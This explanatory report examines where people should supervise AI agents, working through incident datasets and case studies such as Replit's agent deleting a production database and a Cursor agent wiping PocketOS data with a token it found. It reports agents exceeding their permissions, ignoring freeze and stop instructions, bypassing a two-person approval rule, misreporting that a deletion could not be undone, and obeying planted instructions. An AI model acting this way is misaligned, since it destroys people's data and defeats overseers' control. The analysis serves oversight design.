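# Where Humans Should Supervise AI Agents Across the Development Lifecycle

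## What does it mean to supervise an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. A chatbot can reply to a customer's complaint about a broken kettle, while an agent can also look up the order, work out what the shop owes and pay the customer. Supervising an agent means deciding beforehand what it may do and making sure people can notice and correct what it does. Most of these people work for the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, which may or may not have built it.

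Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day. The agent can read orders, issue refunds and email customers. Assume for simplicity that it proposes one refund per request, with a refund of zero when the shop owes nothing. If nobody checked, 2% of these proposals would be wrong. That is 20 mistakes a day, or about 7,300 a year, some in the customer's favour and some in the shop's. Whether the shop can tolerate this depends on the price of its goods as well as the error rate, because 20 wrong refunds a day could ruin a shop that sells watches but might be bearable for one that sells socks.

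### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. Its central component is a large language model, which by itself only produces text. Ordinary software turns parts of that text into tool calls and feeds the results back to the model. A tool call is one action through software, such as looking up an order or sending an email. A typical refund takes at least three tool calls, so the shop's agent makes about 3,000 a day.

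The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives a fuller list of an agent's parts. Besides the model, an agent has instructions, which for the shop would include its refund policy, and often a memory that holds information from earlier conversations. Tools connect the agent to the order database, the payment system and the mail server. Permissions limit what it may see, use or change through those tools, and logs record what it did.

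Instructions and permissions are easy to confuse, but they limit an agent in different ways. If the shop writes "never refund more than $100" into the instructions, the limit holds only as long as the model follows them. Setting the payment tool to reject anything above $100 enforces the limit whatever the model produces. IMDA prefers to set limits through permissions wherever feasible.

The terms for an agent's parts are not yet settled. In a 2026 post, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and includes the instructions and guardrails in the harness. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the software that runs the agent's loop. More usefully, Anthropic observes that each part is a possible point of oversight, while most policy discussion covers only the model. This is fairly good news for a software team, which cannot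 retrain the model but can usually change the other parts.

### Checking actions and checking answers

An AI agent's wrong action can take effect before anyone has seen it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 governments, gives this as a reason why agents' failures can do more harm than those of systems that produce text for people to review. A wrong answer does no damage until somebody relies on it, so a reader has at least a chance to notice the error first. The reader may still miss it, and customers do rely on what a shop's chatbot tells them.

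This matters more for some tools than for others. Reading an order changes nothing in the shop's records. The shop can sometimes recover a mistaken refund, but it loses some goodwill. It can't take back an email after sending it. IMDA uses emails to outside parties as its example of an action that is hard to reverse, and contrasts them with meetings, which an agent can reschedule.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, point out that a person overseeing an agent has to judge its actions as well as its output. Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong order for the right customer, applies the policy correctly to that order, pays, and sends a courteous email. Anyone who reads only the email will miss the mistake, which shows up in the second line of the log, where the order number differs from the one in the complaint. Mitchell, Ghosh and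 Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list similar failures, in which agents call real tools with wrong inputs, misreport what a tool returned, or describe their own work in ways that conceal a failure. They add that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can properly review them.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people must assess agents in real time, which seems too strong as a general rule. Their premises show that reading final outputs is not enough and that testing before release cannot cover every sequence of steps. But when an action is easy to reverse, a person who reads the log the next morning may do nearly as well as one who watches live. The case for live supervision is strongest for payments, deletions and messages.

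### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action space and its autonomy both affect how much supervision it needs, and people often confuse the two. Its action space is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do. Its autonomy is how much it decides and does between points where a person takes part.

An agent's autonomy and its action-space can change independently. With the same three tools, the refund agent may need a clerk's consent before every payment, or it may make payments all day without asking anyone. If an agent needs no consent for anything but can only read orders and email customers, adding the payment tool changes the risk it poses, even though nobody has relaxed an approval rule.

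In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe an agent that has a great deal of autonomy but almost no powers, because it runs in the background all day without supervision but has only a calculator. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, since a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before each action. They grade autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operator (who does most of the work and calls on the agent for help) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

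In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user can be another AI agent. The shop could therefore lower its agent's autonomy by having a second agent approve the refunds, without involving a person. The second agent might well catch errors, but its approval would not be human supervision, which is why the definition above mentions a person.

Taking away the payment tool is also more dependable than lowering autonomy, because it works even when no one is watching. Lowering autonomy works only as well as the person who takes part, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it as they are supposed to, which psychologists call automation bias.

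### What a supervisor does

Engineers dealt with this kind of job long before language models existed. The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, applied the term to aircraft, power stations and undersea vehicles. Its simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

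They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five functions:

- **Plan:** decide what the machine should do, and when it should stop.
- **Teach:** turn the plan into commands the machine can carry out.
- **Monitor:** watch it run and make small adjustments.
- **Intervene:** break in to stop a task, start another or take over by hand.
- **Learn:** use the experience to plan better next time.

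The functions feed back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring leads to adjustments almost at once, an intervention leads to new commands after a while, and lessons reach the next plan only after a long delay. Sheridan and Hennessy call the second function "instruct". The word "teach" comes from Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, where the list has six entries because Sheridan counts discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate step. The longer list has some merit, since people must notice a failure before they can intervene.

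Sheridan's cycle describes operators who already have a machine in front of them. An AI agent also has a history before anyone switches it on, and it helps to divide its life into three periods: before building, during building and testing, and after release. Testing here includes a staged pilot, a trial in steps, each of which gives the agent more users, cases or permissions once it has met set conditions. An early step often runs in shadow mode: the agent proposes actions, and the deployer records them and compares them with what staff did, without carrying them out. Planning belongs mainly to the first period, teaching to the second, and monitoring and intervening to the third, but each function has some work in every period. For the refund agent the work might look like this:

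| Function | Before building | During building and testing | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decide which refunds an agent should handle at all | Set the error rate that would end the trial | Revise limits when products or policy change |
| Teach | Write down the refund desk's unwritten rules | Write the instructions and set the permissions | Correct the instructions after mistakes |
| Monitor | Measure how often human staff get refunds wrong | Compare proposals with staff decisions | Watch payments and read samples of the logs |
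| Intervene | Name the person who may switch the agent off | Practise stopping it | Pause it, take over cases, recover money |
| Learn | Study past disputes | Change the design after failed tests | Take complaints into the next plan |

Intervening after release includes repair. Rollback returns the agent, or the data it changed, to an earlier recorded state. If the earlier state cannot be restored, as with an email the customer has already read, the shop has to use a compensating action. This is a new action that offsets the old one, such as sending a correction and an apology.

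Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers had first shown them Sheridan's five functions, which date from the age of autopilots. That may explain some of the resemblance between the drawings and Sheridan's scheme, so the differences are probably more informative. Teaching largely merged into planning, because a plan in plain English already serves as the agent's instructions. Reviewing finished work became a separate stage. Developers saved lessons in files for the agent to use next time, whereas in Sheridan's scheme the supervisor remembers them. They also added a waiting stage, during which they left the agent running and did other work or, in one case, watched YouTube.

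The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 likewise focused on setting the agent up and reviewing its work afterwards, and rarely watched it run. Twelve of them worked for the same company as the researchers, so the sample is narrow. Both studies also concern software, which Reid and colleagues consider something of an exception among agent tasks because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. A clerk handling refunds, for example, has no test suite to run. Still, even expert users with their own work at stake mostly did not watch the agent, which matters to any deployer who counts on somebody watching it all day.

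### Who can control what

Several organisations may be involved in building and deploying one agent. In the refund case, one company trains the model, a second builds the refund software on top of it, and the shop deploys the agent. A large firm may have more than one of these roles.

Developers control how the agent is built before the shop uses it. The model company decides, for example, whether training rewards the model for pausing when a request is ambiguous. The software company decides which tools exist, what the logs record, and what a clerk sees on the screen when the agent asks for consent. If the software company didn't build a way to hold a payment, the shop can't add one by changing a setting.

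The deployer decides whether to use an agent for refunds, which permissions to grant, which actions need consent, and how many people to assign and how much to train them. IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, including agents they bought. It advises them to settle obligations in the contract and to ask vendors for features such as logs of tool calls; if a vendor cannot supply them, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

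Users, who include both staff and customers, have the least control. Staff who work with an agent can sometimes set its limits. For example, Anthropic lets people who use Claude mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. The shop's customers have no such settings. They can complain, but those who received too little have far more reason to do so than those who received too much, so the complaints won't be representative of the shop's 20 daily errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight should be a joint effort, but that nearly all of it now falls on users, who mostly lack the means to do it well.

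### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

A person can supervise an agent's action in three ways. A human in the loop decides on the action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches while the agent acts and can step in. A reviewer examines what the agent has already done.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. If the refund waits, the person is in the loop, even if the required sign-off has become routine. If the refund goes ahead, the person is on the loop. The test covers the person's causal role but not whether they are paying attention. Other writers use "in the loop" more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, also include giving feedback and labelling data.

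The usual way to put a person in the loop is an approval gate, where an action cannot go ahead until a person consents. In escalation, the agent passes a case or decision to a person with the authority to settle it, for example because two rules it must follow conflict. The deployer sets approval gates in advance, whereas escalation often depends on the agent recognising that it should ask.

The three positions take very different amounts of the shop's staff time. If a clerk needs one minute to check a refund, a gate on all 1,000 takes nearly 17 hours of work a day. A clerk on the loop during a ten-hour day would see a new refund every 36 seconds, and could stop one only if the payment system held it first. A reviewer who reads 50 random cases the next morning needs under an hour, but should expect to find only one of the 20 errors, after the shop has paid the money. *What UI Design Can Do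 For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls this last kind asynchronous, because the reviewer works from logs or audits at intervals. It is mostly useful for correcting the agent's later behaviour.

Even within the loop, what a person can see depends on their position. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, observes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single action. A manager who approves a plan to "refund customers whose parcels arrived damaged" cannot spot an extra zero in one payment. The survey adds that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person has been notified but had no control over the action.

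## How many agent failures can be put down to missing human oversight?

Nobody can yet give a reliable percentage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 documented incidents. Its counts imply that in 22% to 76% of the cases where the agent took the lead, people could not see, limit, stop or undo what it was doing. The share that a supervisor would have prevented is harder to estimate, because a person who can step in may still miss the error.

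### What the claim means

Two things have to go wrong before a mistaken refund reaches a customer: the agent makes the error, and nothing stops it. To say that missing oversight caused the failure is to make a claim about something that didn't happen, namely that a supervisor would have caught the error. The claim has two parts, which multiply:

**preventable share = share of failures a person could have reached in time × chance that the person would have caught them**

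A failure counts as caught only if someone notices and stops it. The chance of catching a failure must be specific to the failures that human oversight could reach, because these may be easier or harder to spot than the rest.

Suppose the online shop's agent makes 20 wrong refunds a day with no one checking, and the shop is considering having a clerk approve every refund above $50. If 8 of the 20 wrong refunds are above $50, and the clerk would catch three in four of those, the preventable share is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%. The shop can therefore put six mistakes a day down to the missing clerk. The other 14 would have happened anyway, because 12 were too small to need approval and the clerk would have approved the other two.

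The answer depends on the kind of oversight. A clerk who approves every refund could stop all 20 mistakes, but would have to read 1,000 refunds a day and would probably catch a smaller fraction of the errors. Someone who reads the log the next morning can't stop any of them before the money has gone. When a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds, a person watching the screen had no real chance to stop it. An approval gate on deletions would have given them time to intervene.

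Percentages for different missing safeguards can also add up to more than 100. If the agent pays out $900 by mistake, a $100 limit in the payment tool would have stopped it and a clerk might have too, so an investigator could fairly blame the absence of either. Safety engineers therefore describe a chain of causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) takes this idea from fields such as aviation, where one widely used scheme has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. The paper's own scheme for agents has three categories: how developers built the system, the circumstances it ran in, and its errors of understanding or judgement. Supervision is not a separate category, so an investigator using the scheme has to remember to ask who was responsible for supervising the agent.

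### The study of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues started from two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505). Both summarise public reports of harm or controversy and link to press coverage. They searched the combined 3,754 records for the names of 98 agent products, for the collections' own "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". The search returned 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates.

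They then checked each candidate against its news reports and excluded 255, leaving 695. Of those excluded, 135 did not involve an agent, 52 involved no actual failure, and 68 concerned harm that did not arise between the agent and the people around it, such as a dispute over training data. Two of the researchers had separately screened the same 50 candidates, and their agreement was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

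The researchers read a random 280 of the 2,775 records the search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in the two collections, so the 695 are perhaps three quarters of those that qualify. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which gives some confidence in the categories but less in the counts.

The categories are 12 "failure modes", which the researchers drew up by reading 200 of the incidents and then revised over more than sixteen rounds. One incident can have several modes. Two coders independently labelled 139 incidents, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the mode. These are good scores, although people who wrote a codebook together tend to agree more than people new to it would.

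The coders also divided the incidents by autonomy (kappa 0.95). In the 453 low-autonomy cases, a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead, and the person only delegated the task, approved the agent's proposals or observed its actions afterward.

These groups don't quite match the everyday meaning of "supervised" and "unsupervised". Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly, so the low-autonomy group includes chatbots and smart speakers, such as an Alexa that played music at full volume at 2 a.m. until the police unplugged it. The high-autonomy group is closer to what most people now mean by an agent, but it includes both agents whose users approved a plan in advance and those whose users saw only a summary afterwards.

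Six of the 12 modes describe a person who could not see, limit, stop or undo what the agent did:

| Failure mode | All 695 incidents | The 242 high-autonomy incidents | Share of the 242 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility: the user can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 | 8% |
| Insufficient control: the user can't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 36 | 15% |
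| Undetected failure: no one notices the error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 | 16% |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 | 22% |
| Failed intervention or handoff: someone tries to stop it or take over, and can't | 42 | 17 | 7% |
| No effective repair: those affected can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 | 8% |

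The remaining modes include users not knowing they are talking to an AI, agents going beyond what the user asked for, and people growing dependent on agents.

The clearest contrast in the table is in "no timely intervention", which applies to 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the low-autonomy ones (6 of 453). Some of this difference follows from the definitions, since a person who takes part at every step usually has a chance to object. The two groups also come from different periods, with most of the high-autonomy incidents falling in the later years of the 2016 to 2026 range.

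Undetected failures show the opposite pattern, making up 16% of the high-autonomy incidents but 25% of the low-autonomy ones (114 of 453), in which a person took part throughout. In one of the 114, the consultancy Deloitte used a language model to help write an A$440,000 report for an Australian government department. An academic outside the firm spotted invented references in the report after it was published. Having a person involved therefore does not guarantee that someone will notice a failure.

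### From the counts to a range

Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 242 high-autonomy incidents had at least one of these six modes. Adding up the column would count some incidents twice, but the counts still set limits on the total.

At least 54 incidents had one or more of the six modes, because 54 had the most common one, "no timely intervention". The total would be exactly 54 if every incident with one of the other five modes also had that one. It could be at most 19 + 36 + 38 + 54 + 17 + 20 = 184, if no incident had more than one of the six. The share therefore lies between 22% (54/242) and 76% (184/242).

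Neither end of the range is very likely. "Undetected failure" means that nobody noticed the error in time, while "no timely intervention" means that the failure was visible but nobody had time to act. An incident with several errors could have both codes, but most incidents with either code probably have only one. If none had both, the minimum would rise to 92 incidents, or 38%. The maximum is unlikely because the coders assigned 386 modes of all kinds to the 242 incidents, about 1.6 each, so there is a good deal of overlap, and some of it must surely be among these six. A figure near the middle of the range seems most plausible. Anyone with the incident-by-incident codes could quickly calculate the exact figure.

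The preventable share of failures could be higher or lower than this range. Even if better oversight had given a person the chance to catch every one of these failures, they would have missed some. If they caught half, which is purely an assumption, 22% to 76% would become 11% to 38%. In the 17 cases of failed intervention, somebody had already noticed the problem and tried to stop it or hand it over, but lacked a control that worked.

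On the other hand, a supervisor might have prevented incidents that have none of the six modes. The table leaves out the most common mode among high-autonomy incidents, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for (91 of 242). One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. An approval gate on purchases would have worked quite well in that case. Adding this mode to the six raises the minimum to 38% and the maximum to 100%, so the counts hardly narrow down the answer.

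Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe only the public record and shouldn't be read as the frequency of failures in actual use. They also infer, from finding all 12 failure modes at both levels of autonomy, that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form a failure takes rather than whether it happens. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because agents at one level could still fail ten times as often as agents at the other. Comparing the failure rates would require knowing how many agents were running at each level.

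### Other counts of causes

Two other datasets come closer to listing missing oversight as a cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) assigns a root cause to each of 199 agent incidents. The most common cause is "untrusted instruction" (82 incidents, 41%), where the agent follows text that an attacker planted in something it reads. The closest label to missing oversight is "unchecked authority", which accounts for at least 21 incidents (11%).

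That 11% is probably an undercount, because the labellers had to choose the single best-fitting cause for each incident. Wang and colleagues describe a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. The agent did not have to pass an approval gate before exporting them. A labeller limited to one cause would most naturally choose untrusted instruction, so the totals would not include the missing gate. An author checked 30 of the labels and agreed with all of them, but that shows only that the labellers applied the scheme consistently.

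The other count comes from industrial robots, a field with decades of accident investigation. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing blame in groups of agents, sorts 42 robot-accident records, mostly from US safety agencies. In 11 of them (26%), a required safeguard was missing: the machine's power had not been locked off, a safety guard had been bypassed, or the supervisor was absent. Single wrong commands also account for 11. The comparison with software agents is loose, and an absent supervisor is only one of the missing safeguards counted here.

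### Why a share of incidents doesn't measure an effect

In a third dataset, harm was much less common where a person had to approve the agent's consequential actions, but this may overstate how well human approval works. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events, including security flaws that researchers had demonstrated but that had harmed nobody. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, real harm occurred in 8% of those where a person had to approve consequential actions, 24% of those where the agent was semi-autonomous, and 54% of those where it was fully autonomous.

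Kumar and colleagues show that the apparent reduction in harm from approval gates, by a factor of nearly seven, mostly reflects how each event became public. Of the 25 approval-gated records, 23 are researchers' demonstrations or responsibly reported flaws, which almost never involve real harm. The other two came from actual use, and both involved harm. Among fully autonomous agents, 33 of 59 records came from actual use, and 30 of those involved harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the share of records involving harm was 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous ones and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Even these adjusted figures are weak evidence, because only two approval-gated cases involved harm.

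A larger collection would not solve the problem by itself, because incident records leave out the agents that ran without trouble. Suppose 100 shops each have an agent that makes 20 mistakes a day, and half the shops employ a clerk who catches 80% of the mistakes. The unsupervised shops let through 1,000 a day and the supervised ones 200, so 83% of the resulting incidents have no supervisor. If the clerks caught nothing but only 17 of the 100 shops employed one, the share would also be 83%. Someone who saw only the incidents could not tell whether the clerks caught 80% of the mistakes or none.

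Telling them apart would require knowing how many shops employ clerks. Kumar and colleagues note that other fields have the same difficulty. NASA, for example, says its voluntary aviation reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen overall.

### What incident records leave out

Most records also lack the facts needed to decide whether a person could have stepped in. According to Wang and colleagues, neither of their two collections includes how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the outcome, or who was harmed. These are nearly all the facts one would want for estimating the first half of the formula. The researchers had to infer autonomy from news reports, and used only two levels because the reports would not support more.

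Kumar and colleagues tried to record such details but mostly could not find them. In 390 of their 487 records (80%), the sources do not mention how any safeguard performed. The agent's tool access is unknown in all 487. They sensibly treat unmentioned details as missing information, since a news story may not mention a reviewer even if there was one. Counting such stories as evidence of missing oversight would make the total far too high.

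Often only companies hold the details. Ezell and colleagues explain that incident databases rely largely on public and voluntary information, which leaves out sensitive material such as the agent's browser history and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). They want companies to keep logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and information about its tools, and to give investigators these records and access to the system on request. Timestamped logs would show how long a person had to step in. Investigators would also need a record of what was on that person's screen to judge whether they could have spotted the error.

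Press coverage also biases the evidence. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied how organisations responded to AI incidents, using 9,705 entries from three collections, with one news article for each. They point out that lawsuits, fines and public statements are likely to reach the press, while engineering fixes and changes to monitoring usually stay in internal documents. If an organisation quietly adds a second human reviewer after a failure, outsiders won't hear of it. Errors that a supervisor catches in time also go mostly unreported, because they seldom become incidents.

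The second half of the formula, the chance that a person catches an error within reach, has to come from other sources. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that most research on overseeing AI is either controlled experiments on artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, with little observation of people at work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage.

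An experiment could avoid much of this difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the model and task the same, varying only how people are involved, and asking each time whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone the failure. A deployer could run a similar experiment with its own agent and past cases, and would learn more about what share of its failures oversight could prevent than from any public database.

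### Percentages in circulation

Much more exact figures circulate online, such as the 31.1% that ChatSee, a vendor, gives for breakdowns in "resolution and escalation". That category includes both agents that fail to solve the customer's problem and agents that fail to pass the case to a person. Only the second kind of failure has much to do with oversight, so the figure would overstate the role of missing oversight even if the count were accurate.

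A viral claim from January 2026 that human checks cut agent failures by 78% has no traceable study behind it. God of Prompt, the X account that posted it, said on the same day that agents working alone had an error rate of 40% on complex tasks, compared with 8% for agents with human checks. Blockchain.News' *AI ROI Comparison* (2026) repeated these figures, but they also lack a named study, and there is no indication of what the tasks were, how many there were or what counted as an error. The accompanying cost figures are not comparable, because one is $50,000 a month in wasted computing charges and the other is $12,000 in total costs.

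A different 78% figure has some data behind it. Ijaz's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) for AI Agents* describes a team that ran agents for customer support, document summaries and code review at a software company. After the team added several kinds of human review, critical errors on high-stakes tasks fell from 23.4% to 5.1%, a drop of 78%. This can't be the source of the viral claim, because the account covers 14 months of the team's work on a system it launched in March 2025.

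About four fifths of that drop came from the agent making fewer errors, not from people catching them. Ijaz also reports that the agent's accuracy without help on high-stakes tasks rose from 76.6% to 91.2%, so its own error rate fell from 23.4% to 8.8%, which is 14.6 of the 18.3 percentage points. Ijaz credits the improvement to the reviewers' corrections, which the team used to train the agent. That may be right, but there was no comparison group, and other things could have changed over the 14 months. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The same $840,000 in losses appears as a six-month total in one table and a yearly total in another.

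If the error rates are roughly right, reviewers at the end of the period were reducing the error rate from 8.8% to 5.1%. This means the preventable share for that team's arrangement was about 42% of the critical errors the agent would have made without review.

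## Where was supervision missing in the best-documented failures?

Supervision was mostly missing before release, when people were deciding what the agent could access. Six of eight failures between July 2025 and November 2026 lacked a checkpoint that belonged in the design or testing stage. In at least four of those six, narrower permissions or ordinary software practice would have prevented the harm without anyone watching the agent. These cases are public because the people involved were angry, well known or obliged to explain themselves, so the proportions may not hold for other failures.

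### Instructions that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app with the coding agent on Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. As *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts, he had worked with the agent for nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told it to "freeze" the code, meaning it should change nothing more. The agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. Dhaka Stream, a Bangladeshi news site, reports that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

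A software team can enforce a freeze by locking the code and the database. Lemkin's freeze was only a sentence in a chat, like a refund limit written into an agent's instructions. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces a post in which he complains that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion. The sensible response would have been to remove its access to live data, but Lemkin could not easily do that because Replit had apparently not separated the development and production databases.

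The missing checkpoint should therefore have come while Replit was building its product. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company later separated the two databases.

The agent's statements about its own mistake were no help. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it apologised for a "catastrophic failure". It also wrongly told Lemkin that nothing could reverse the deletion. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide describes a rollback feature for both code and database changes, and Replit recovered the data. A user in Lemkin's position would do better to ask the company or read the guide than to ask the agent that has just failed.

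Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had similar trouble in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). She had tried it on a test inbox for some weeks without problems, but when she connected it to her larger, real inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

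According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier parts of a long session so that the rest fits within the model's text limit. A bigger inbox means more text and so more compaction. If the test inbox was too small to trigger it, weeks of good behaviour there could not have revealed the fault.

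Yue then repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it carried on. Her commands, like her earlier rule about consent, were text for the model to act on, so they were no more dependable as a safeguard. She could not halt the program from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. PC Gamer reports that the cause was a "rookie error", though her job suggests she was not a novice.

Before she started, the simplest fix was to let the agent read emails but not delete them. She wanted suggestions, which required only reading. With that limit, the agent couldn't have deleted anything even if it forgot her instruction.

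### Access that bypassed the reviewer

Amazon required two people to approve any change to its production systems, but its own coding agent, Kiro, bypassed that rule in December 2025 while fixing a bug at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. Wang and colleagues attribute the bypass to elevated access that Kiro had inherited from an engineer. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relays a report that the agent set out to "delete and re-create the environment". A service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

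Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also says no customer contacted it about the interruption. Some employees gave the *Financial Times* a different account. One, quoted by The Decoder, said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that there had been at least two outages, "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon calls the claim about a second AWS outage entirely false.

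The two sides disagree more about blame than about supervision. Both accounts are consistent with the agent having used access it should not have had. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same deletion, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a working environment. Companies rely on that hesitation when they give trusted staff broad access, and an agent that inherits this access may not hesitate.

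Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, among other safeguards. This human check seems to happen when somebody requests access, before the agent starts work. A reviewer at that point has time to think, which a person watching the deletion would not have had.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses, had no such gate. It lost its production database on 24 April 2026, as its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

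To do so, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that software uses in place of a password, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens gave full access to the account, including permission to delete. Railway did not ask for confirmation. The volume held both the live data and the backups, because Railway stored them together.

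The newest remaining backup was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", a message listing the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence, since a language model will produce a plausible explanation of a disaster whether or not it matches what happened. The token's permissions and the single deletion command are better evidence, and they point to decisions that people made, or failed to make, long before that Friday. PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file where the agent could find it, and Railway neither limited the token's permissions nor warned PocketOS how broad they were.

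Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can type the name too, and email approval would work only if the agent had no access to the mailbox.

Railway's chief executive replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", much as Replit's had said nine months earlier. Crane was in dispute with Railway and had contacted lawyers, so his account is not neutral, but Railway's later changes support his main complaint. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full. The mistake had taken nine seconds to make. Railway then applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely, which gives people time to notice such mistakes, and added other guardrails.

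### Reviewers without the facts

At least one failure at Amazon's retail business happened even though a person was in the loop. In March 2026 the shopping site had several serious outages in a week, including a six-hour outage that blocked checkout, account access and pricing for millions of customers, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one did widespread damage. The note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors and described safeguards for new uses of generative AI as "not yet fully established".

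Amazon later said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* reports that the company blamed an engineer who had followed bad advice from an AI agent, which had relied on an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon knows more about its outages than any outsider, but it also sells AI tools, so the note it wrote for its own engineers deserves some weight.

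Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon added a requirement that a more senior engineer sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The company may also have begun a 90-day "code safety reset", according to *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, a post on the US political blog Legal Insurrection.

The added review probably would not have caught the wiki error. According to Amazon, the agent only gave advice and the engineer acted on it, so the change might not have counted as AI-assisted. A senior reviewer would also have needed to know that the wiki page was out of date, because the agent's advice matched it. Removing old pages, or trying each change on a small part of the site first, might have helped more and taken less of the senior engineers' time.

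The most serious candidate since August 2026 has a similar weakness, although its cause is disputed. In mid-November, outages hit Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the bank and NSA outages to botched software patches. AI models had been finding security flaws quickly, and technical teams were racing to fix them before attackers could use them.

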